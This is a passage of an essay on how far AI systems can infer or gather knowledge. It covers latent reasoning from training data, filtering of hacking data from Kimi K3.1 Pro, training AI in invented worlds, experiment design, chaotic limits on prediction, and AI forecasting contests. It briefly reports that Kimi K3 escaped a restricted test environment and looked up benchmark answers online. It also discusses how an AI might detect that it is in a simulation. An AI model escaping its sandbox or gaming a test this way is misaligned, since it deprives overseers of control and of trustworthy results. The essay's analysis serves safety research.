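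In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) were the first to show that language models can make this kind of inference from scattered training examples. They invented names such as "City 50337" for five real cities, including Paris, and trained GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between these and other cities. In one example, City 50337 was 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. None of the examples identified the city, and every city given by its real name was at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model couldn't just pick a near neighbour.

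The researchers then asked what City 50337 was, which country it was in and what people ate there. The prompt contained none of the distances, and the model could not reason in writing before answering. It still answered correctly considerably more often than lucky guessing would explain. In other tasks, models learned whether a coin was biased from examples that each showed one toss, and worked out the definition of a function from examples of its inputs and outputs.

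This makes it harder to monitor what a model knows, because the conclusion never appears in the training text and the model doesn't have to write it down. The method was unreliable, and GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions. GPT-4 did better on every task the researchers gave to both models.

GPT-3.5 used the evidence very inefficiently. One distance places the city on a circle, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third shows which is correct. Somebody with a globe could therefore find Paris from a handful of measurements, while GPT-3.5 received about 5,000 examples for each city. This suggests that a stronger reasoner might learn much more from the same hints.

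But the model had already read about Paris thousands of times, so it only had to match a position on the map to a city it knew. If a filter had removed every mention of Paris, the distances would still have shown that there was a city in northern France, but not its name or its food. Dangerous knowledge is probably a mixture of facts that can be worked out from other data, like the city's position, and facts that have to come from a source, like its name. Nobody has measured the proportions.

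The later filtering experiments also provide some evidence about whether models can infer what was withheld. Rathi and Radford left biology in the training text, and their models didn't reconstruct medicine from it. O'Brien and colleagues' models kept most of general biology and didn't work out the material that had been removed. These models were tiny by 2026 standards, though. The systems that found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture can follow much longer chains of reasoning, and no one has published a comparable test that withheld a science from a model of that strength.

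### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing hacking data

The largest public case is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot had noticed its models getting steadily better at breaking into software during training, although nobody had set out to teach them this. The company traced the skill to text about security in the general training data and security exercises among the practice tasks. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming material.

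Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. In each test, the model received a program with a recently disclosed flaw, the program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The unfiltered version succeeded in 90.5% of the tests and the released one in 81%. Their predecessor, Kimi K3, had succeeded in 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

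The unfiltered version scored 57.2 percentage points higher than K3, and filtering removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. This fraction understates the effect of filtering, because scores have little room to move near the top of the scale. The same 9.5-point drop doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. Measured by the logarithm of the odds of success, filtering removed a little over a quarter of the improvement, so most of it survived by either measure.

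One explanation is that general skill made up for the missing specific knowledge. A model that understands programs well enough to repair them can often work out how they fail without having read about attacks. This explanation is likely because the model had the source code containing the flaw, so the task required little outside information. Medical exams require facts about drugs and diseases that nobody can deduce, which may be why filtering did so much more damage to Rathi and Radford's models.

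But the comparison can't confirm this explanation. According to Maier, K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Moonshot made its cuts in that later training, so anything K3 had originally learned about hacking may still have been in the weights. The general programming data may also have taught much of the same material, since programmers learn about dangerous errors to avoid them. And K3.1 Pro received far more practice than K3 on many kinds of tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of general skill.

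A better experiment would train filtered and unfiltered versions at several levels of general ability. If general skill replaces specific knowledge, the gap between them should shrink as ability rises. Rathi and Radford found that the gap grew, but their result was for medicine and small models. Moonshot published the comparison at only one level of ability.

Kimi K3 is a possible counterexample to the idea that general skill is enough. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes tests by British and American government institutes in which K3 was better at exploiting software flaws than earlier open-weight models but far worse than the leading American ones. The article suggests that the reason may be distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. If the stronger model refuses to discuss attacks, the model trained on its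 output could gain a lot of general ability but learn very little about hacking. Distillation would then have filtered out hacking knowledge by accident, and this would have worked fairly well for a time.

Moonshot sought to limit K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, not to make the model harmless. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it aims not to release open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the filtered model on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on three of the networks it still matched Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI had no unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro for comparison, so the test doesn't show how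 much the filtering reduced its hacking ability.

### When somebody supplies the missing facts

O'Brien and colleagues also gave their filtered models an open-book exam. They wrote 1,000 questions about the removed subject. An expert could answer each one from memory, but a layperson would first have to read the summary of a particular scientific paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included that summary, so filtering had removed the facts without removing the models' ability to read about them.

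Filtering protects much less when a model can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help, which limits the extra danger. This argument holds for a single clear summary, but it holds less well when the relevant facts are spread across a hundred technical papers, because a strong model could do the hard work of finding and combining them for someone who couldn't.

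Some methods make a model worse at using information on a forbidden subject even when that information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues got better protection by adding one of these methods to the filtering, but none of the combinations they tried withstood every attack.

The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train one model without the sensitive material and connect that model to a database of the material only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. Whoever runs the database would then control access to the knowledge.

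An AI system that can act may fetch information its developers didn't mean it to have. Constantin mentions that in August Kimi K3 escaped the restricted environment where testers were running it and looked up a benchmark's answers online. A system with this ability could fill a gap in its own knowledge, provided it knew or guessed what it was missing.

### Raising an AI in an invented world

Some writers would go much further and keep all real-world data out of training. *A way to make solving alignment 10 000 times easier* proposes a simulated world with its own books, pictures and videos, but no computers, no programming and no mention of AI. An AI system trained there would be less likely to think its world might be a simulation, or to know how to break out of one.

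*Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* proposes using such worlds to test an AI system's character. Agents would grow up together, cooperating and competing, until one of them gained enormous power and had to choose, for example, between sacrificing itself to bring all the others back to life and ruling forever. Human judges would watch from outside and keep their verdicts from the agents, so the agents couldn't learn to please them. The test works only if the agents believe their world is real.

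*We should train frontier AIs on a synthetic world not ours* proposes having today's models write the text of a consistent but completely different world, then training a new model on that text. When the new model had a real job to do, people would tell it only the facts the job required. In a debate about the idea, Liron Shapira objected that knowledge is connected, so an agent that knew all of physics except special relativity would run into the contradictions that led physicists to the theory and would discover it too. The author replied that this applies to a copy of our world with a piece missing, but that the gaps in a wholly invented world wouldn't point to anything real.

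The reply is partly right, because an invented world could leave out real physics, as titotal's computer-generated apple did. But the invented text would have to come from models trained on our text, and the author accepts that it might carry traces of our world. Current models can sometimes recognise a writer from a few sentences or work out where someone took a photograph of an almost empty sky. If each of a trillion words carried a millionth of a bit of information about our world, the total could be as much as a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, though no one knows the real figure. The author hopes to use each generation of models to find and remove such traces before training the next, and admits that the margin for error is small.

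An AI system would need much less evidence to suspect that an outside world exists than to work out what it is like, as the people in "That Alien Message" found. A model in an invented world might notice that its books were oddly alike and conclude that a machine had written them. It couldn't deduce the name of the company that built it or the layout of the building, because those are arbitrary facts. To manipulate its operators, a system would need to understand human psychology. That would be harder to hide, because even invented stories would probably have characters who think and bargain much as people do.

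A capable system could also check whether it is in a simulation. *Distinguishing test from training* discusses an AI system that measures how much computing power its world seems to contain, because a simulation would have less than a real universe. The operators could in principle catch every such check and fake the result, or give the system a false memory of having run it. But they would have to anticipate every test that a much better reasoner might invent, and one mistake could reveal the simulation. Models trained on ordinary text already often suspect that they are being tested, sometimes wrongly, as when Gemini 3 mistook a newsletter about real events for fiction.

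The proposal would have serious drawbacks even if the deception worked. One commenter pointed out that having no AI systems trained on the real world is impractical, because people would have to give up almost everything they now use them for. As long as other developers kept training ordinary models, those models would have the knowledge that this one lacked. The author is more worried about theft, because someone who stole the weights could tell the model about the real world and would then have a very powerful reasoner with none of the safeguards.

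## Gathering new information, and what stays unpredictable

An AI system that checks whether its world is a simulation collects evidence as well as reasoning from it. Most capable systems now collect evidence by searching the web, running programs or asking people questions. One could therefore fairly object that a limit based on a fixed body of evidence does not describe an intelligent agent, which can gather more.

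The objection is right that such an agent isn't confined to the folder. Outside the room, intelligence also helps the agent choose what to find out, and a good choice can save an enormous amount of work.

### Ten batches or two thousand

Suppose a chemist wants to find the smallest share of hardener that makes a resin set. As far as she knows, this threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each test batch either sets or stays liquid, which shows whether its share of hardener is above or below the threshold. If she starts at one half and always tests the middle of the remaining interval, each batch halves the interval. After ten batches the interval is 1/1,024 long, so she knows the threshold to within a thousandth.

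If she picks the shares at random instead, the average length of the remaining interval after n batches is 2/(n + 2). She needs about 2,000 batches to reduce it to a thousandth, and she learns nothing from most of them. Once the interval is 0.01 long, she can predict the results of 99 out of 100 random batches because they fall outside it. A batch in the middle of the interval has two equally likely results, so it always provides a full bit. For a precision of one millionth, she would need 20 batches chosen this way or about two million random ones.

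The size of this advantage depends on which tests are available. In the earlier puzzle of the key hidden in one of 1,024 boxes, opening a box shows only whether the key is in that box. Without a signal from the guard, a superintelligence would need about 512 tries on average, the same as anyone else who doesn't open a box twice. Errors also increase the number of tests needed. If each batch of resin gives the wrong result 10% of the time, a test provides at most 0.53 bits, so getting ten bits takes at least 19 tests.

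### What an answer is worth

The chemist should stop testing when more precision would no longer affect anything she does. Decision theorists express this as the value of information, which is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by seeing the evidence before she acts. If U(a) is the expected payoff of action a, and U(a | e) is its expected payoff after result e, then

value = average over e of [max over a of U(a | e)] − max over a of U(a).

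Suppose the doctor's patients have disease A 60% of the time and disease B otherwise, and the right treatment is worth 100 points and the wrong one nothing. Without a test, she treats everyone for A and expects 60 points. A perfect test would raise this to 100, so it is worth 40. A test that is right 90% of the time for both diseases is worth 30. A test that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing, although it provides about 0.03 bits of information about the disease. Even when it points to B, the two diseases are only equally likely, so she has no reason to change the treatment.

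I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has a negative expected value for a Bayesian, because she can always act as she would have without it. Real tests cost money and take time. If waiting for the laboratory made the patient 35 points worse off, only the perfect test would be worth the wait.

An experiment can be valuable where more observation is worthless. Watching more children could never separate the two earlier models of violent games and aggression, but taking the games away could. If playing causes aggression, 10% of the children would then be aggressive, and if aggression causes playing, 50% would be. Suppose researchers take the games from 20 randomly chosen children and only two turn out to be aggressive. This multiplies the odds in favour of the first model by

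(0.1 / 0.5)² × (0.9 / 0.5)¹⁸ ≈ 1,570.

Planning such an experiment takes reasoning, because the planner has to notice where the models disagree. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well language models choose what to investigate. The researchers had language models generate hypotheses from puzzles in recent papers and asked the papers' authors to judge them, with 6,749 scientists taking part. No model proposed a null hypothesis (that a suspected effect doesn't exist) unless the researchers prompted it to. A model with this habit may expect too much from an experiment, but it could still pick a good one, since the same experiment tests both a hypothesis and its null.

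### Time, instruments and access

Suppose each batch of resin takes a day to set. The ten chosen batches then take ten days, because the chemist must see each result before choosing the next batch. With 1,023 moulds, she could test evenly spaced shares all at once and finish in a day. With 31 moulds, she needs two days, because each round divides the interval into 32 parts, and 32 × 32 = 1,024. More equipment can reduce the number of days she needs, but thinking faster doesn't shorten the time the resin takes to set.

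Some information takes a fixed time to gather. A trial that tests whether a drug prevents deaths ten years later takes ten years, however many patients join. Answering other questions requires instruments, as Cavendish needed heavy lead balls and a draught-free room to measure gravity. Some information belongs to others, such as a hospital's patient records or a company's sales figures, so an agent needs permission to see it or has to steal it. Searching the web is easier, but it finds only what somebody has already recorded.

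Amodei bases his forecast of what AI could achieve on limits like these. Economists ask how much output grows when a business adds a little more labour or land, and he suggests asking the same about intelligence. An air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots. Similarly, he expects extra intelligence to help less and less once something else is holding research back. He lists five such limits: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the unpredictability of some systems, constraints from people (such as laws and habits), and the laws of physics.

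Amodei nevertheless expects intelligence to be very valuable in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or changing living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise it could edit genes. Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast and fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He is very sceptical that it could fit a century into one year, because experiments take time and have to build on each other.

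CRISPR is a good example of evidence that a better reasoner could have used sooner, but hindsight makes the step look easier than it was. Biologists knew thousands of odd facts about bacteria, and nothing showed that CRISPR would become so important. A machine that looked for a use for every one of those facts would probably have proposed many tools that didn't work, and somebody would have had to test them.

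### Doing with fewer experiments

Amodei adds in a footnote that AI may also choose experiments better and learn more from the first round, so that the second can focus on the key questions. The chemist's ten batches show how large this gain can be. He also points out that many clinical trials are slow because the drugs barely work. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 1,560 patients in each group to detect a rise in the recovery rate from 50% to 55%, but only about 17 to detect a rise from 50% to 90%. If a machine designed much better drugs, trials would need far fewer patients to show that they worked, though finding rare side effects would still take large numbers.

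Simulations could replace some experiments. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate drugs work, and a simulation correctly classifies 90% of the drugs that work and 90% of those that don't. It would pass 9 that work and 99 that don't, so the laboratory would test 108 drugs instead of 1,000 and miss only one that works.

A simulation works out the consequences of what its designers already believe about a system, without adding new observations. It helps most when they know the underlying laws and the calculation is the hard part. If the designers of a drug simulation leave out one way the liver breaks down the drug, every run will leave it out too, and only a test outside the computer can reveal the mistake.

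Scientists already report that testing is becoming the slow step. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined a survey of scientists with records of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, gives the number surveyed as 637, all in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The scientists also reported a lot of time spent checking AI output and a shift towards safer questions.

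These are researchers' own estimates, and many of the study's authors work for Google, which sells AI. The result still fits Amodei's picture, since the effort needed to produce ideas has fallen faster than the effort needed to run experiments. A longer backlog isn't necessarily bad. A laboratory that can run ten experiments a year will do better with 200 ideas to choose from than with 20, provided it can tell which are the most promising.

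Another company's study suggests why the gains are uneven. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics on a special ChatGPT plan, and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, though people who signed up for such a plan were probably already optimistic about AI.

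### Evidence that nobody can collect

Some information exists but can't be recovered in practice. Suppose somebody burns a letter outdoors. According to the known laws of physics, the ash, smoke, heat and light together still depend on what the letter said. But within an hour the smoke has mixed with the air, and some of the light is a billion kilometres away. As Amodei puts it, "Pudding does not unstir". A good detective might find a copy, or the marks the pen left on the next sheet of the pad. Without such evidence, even a superintelligence could only guess at the letter's contents from what it knew about the writer.

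Human plans can be just as hard to discover. A general may keep her plan in her head and on a few guarded computers, where a spy might get at it. But she may change it next week in response to something that hasn't happened yet, in which case no document today contains the plan she will follow.

In chaotic systems, the missing information consists of differences too small to measure. Repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1, and dropping any whole part each time, shows why these differences matter. In binary, each step removes the first digit after the point, so 0.1011 becomes 0.011, then 0.11, then 0.1. The first digit shows whether the number is at least one half. Someone who has measured the first 20 digits of the starting number can therefore tell whether it is at least one half now and after each of the next 19 steps. If the digits are random, she has only an even chance of guessing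 correctly for the 20th step. To predict one step further, she has to measure one more digit, because she can't work it out from the digits she already has.

Many natural systems behave similarly. If an error doubles every d days, starts at e₀, and makes the forecast useless when it reaches E, the forecast lasts for

T = d × log₂(E / e₀)

days. Halving the initial error adds only one more period d. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate add about 20 days. Amodei applies this to the three-body problem, the motion of three objects under each other's gravity, and concludes that even an incredibly powerful AI could generally predict only slightly further ahead than people and computers can today.

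### AI and the two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather may be harder to predict than the formula suggests. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large features and then spread to the larger ones. If he is right, each improvement in measurement would extend the forecast by less than the last. If successive improvements added four days, two days, one day and so on, the total gain would never exceed eight days. Meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting a particular day's weather at about two weeks.

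AI has improved forecasts within that limit. In 2023 Google DeepMind presented GraphCast, a neural network trained on about four decades of past weather. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat the leading European physics-based model on 90% of 1,380 measures of accuracy. GenCast followed in 2024. It gave probabilities for up to 15 days ahead and did better than the European weather centre's probability forecasts on 97% of measures. Both networks started from much the same observations as the older methods, so the older methods must have fallen some way short of the accuracy those observations allowed.

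One result seems to challenge the limit. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim took GraphCast's forecasts for 2020 and adjusted the starting conditions until the forecasts matched what had happened as closely as possible. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. They conclude that accurate starting conditions would allow forecasts far beyond two weeks.

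Nobody could have made those forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the later weather. The adjustments also partly corrected for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its errors fell by at most 21%. These models may also be less chaotic than the atmosphere. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig found that very small errors grew much too slowly in Pangu-Weather, which would wrongly suggest that there is no limit to how far ahead the weather can be predicted. The two-week figure may be somewhat too low, but these forecasts are only weak evidence that no limit exists.

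An agent can often act well without a forecast that it has no way to make. A farmer can't know whether it will rain on a given day in June, but she can know how much rain usually falls that month and plant accordingly. Sometimes an agent can control an outcome instead of predicting it. Nobody can predict which way a ball balanced on a ridge will roll, because the slightest air movement can tip it either way, but for the same reason a light push is enough to choose the side.

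### Predicting how children's lives will turn out

There is no formula for how fast errors grow in predictions about human lives, so researchers have tried to find the limit by holding a competition. The Fragile Families Challenge used data from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child. Teams received nearly 13,000 variables about each family, collected up to about the child's ninth birthday, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They saw the true outcomes for half of the families and were scored on their predictions for others.

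*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reported that even the best predictions from the 160 teams were not very accurate. On a scale where always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1, the best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A benchmark model did almost as well with only four variables, three about the mother when the child was born and one about the outcome, or something close to it, at age nine.

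The teams were largely wrong about the same children, and the technique a team used made little difference to its errors. We would expect this if the data left out whatever had made those children's lives unusual. But all the teams also learned from the same sample of about 2,000 families, which is small for 13,000 variables, so they may all have missed patterns that a larger sample would reveal.

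In 2024, Ian Lundberg and colleagues, several of whom had organised the challenge, separated these possibilities by dividing prediction error into two parts. One part comes from learning on limited data. The other would remain even with data on an unlimited number of families, because the variables don't capture everything that matters. They also interviewed 40 of the families. They concluded that we should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable even with complex methods and large data sets, because surveys miss some influences, measure others badly, and can't record events that happen after the last interview.

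Larger and more detailed records help predict some outcomes. In 2023 a team led from Denmark trained a model called life2vec on national registers, which list the jobs, incomes and medical visits of about six million Danes day by day. The model was about 11% better than the best existing methods at predicting which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. This result doesn't conflict with the low scores in the challenge, because early death is a different outcome from a teenager's grades and often has a medical history behind it. The low scores came from particular questions and data, and another source of information might improve them.

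### When the best people and the best bots tie

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Forecasting contests now test that prediction better than they did in 2025.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The bots are AI systems that research each question and state a probability. The organisers hide the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

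| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is so small that, if the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce one at least as large 93.5% of the time (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Individual professionals still took the top four places, but in the spring nine of the ten had beaten every bot.

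If both teams had got nearly everything out of the public evidence, we would expect a tie like this, and the bots' improvement would slow as they caught up. It did slow, from almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026 to one point since. But the one-point change could easily be due to chance, and two seasons are too few to show that the bots have stopped improving.

The spring comparison also used only 99 questions, and the plausible range for the true gap ran from the professionals ahead by 4.9 points to the bots ahead by 2.4. Metaculus therefore warns against calling the result a tie. The average can also hide differences between types of question. In the spring the bots did better on questions with numerical answers and worse on multiple-choice ones, though there were few questions of either kind.

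Such differences provide a way to test for a ceiling. Two forecasters with the same evidence and prior, who both make perfect use of them, must give the same probabilities. Let p and q be their forecasts for an event, and let y be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The squared error of their average forecast is

((p + q)/2 − y)² = ½(p − y)² + ½(q − y)² − ¼(p − q)².

If two forecasters have equal errors overall but disagree, their average beats both, so neither was making the best use of their combined evidence. If they typically disagreed by 20 percentage points, averaging would lower the error by 0.01. Averaging also helps under the logarithmic score that Metaculus uses. The Metaculus teams did disagree, since the professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions while many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. But judging by the spread of the scores, a combined team would have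 gained only about half a point per question, so their forecasts must usually have been close.

They may have been close because the teams relied on the same sources. Forecasters who copy the same betting market will match each other, however far the market price is from the ceiling. This matters most for ForecastBench, a test that shows forecasters the current market price on some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells human forecasts, but a correlation that high is hard to explain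 without copying.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether anybody on ForecastBench had improved on the price. Of 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none clearly did better after Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median and one AI system, Cassi, came closest. Their tie with it could mean that the price is already close to the best possible forecast on these questions, or only that neither has found a way to add much to it.

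Steady profits in betting markets would show that prices miss information a forecaster could use. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting the founder of an AI forecasting company, who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. At fair odds, no betting strategy has more than a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing that. But Kalshi has far more than 57,000 customers, and the lucky ones are the most likely to talk about their results, so the story is suggestive at best.

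Some evidence also suggests that better-informed bots forecast better. In Metaculus' *FutureEval* tournaments, winning bots used about 1.7 separate research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the others. This may be because careful developers do everything better, including research. But if more sources do improve forecasts, a bot that relies on one news service can improve by reading more widely, up to the limit set by all public information.

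People and machines can also agree because they make the same mistake. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. Among the failures it lists is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, before the year ended. A single surprise proves little, since events with a 5% probability do happen, but errors in the same direction year after year suggest that both people and machines predicted AI progress much less accurately than they could have.

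The contests so far support Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since AI has matched the best people without clearly passing them, but they don't show that a ceiling on accuracy is the reason. To measure such a ceiling directly, researchers would have to see the same situation play out many times, which is possible in a game. Alexander writes that the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can replay a saved game as often as they like, or change one decision and see what it causes. If war breaks out in 300 of 1,000 replays from the same position, nobody who sees only that position can do better than a forecast of 30%, which has an expected squared error of 0.21. A better forecaster could remove any error above that figure.
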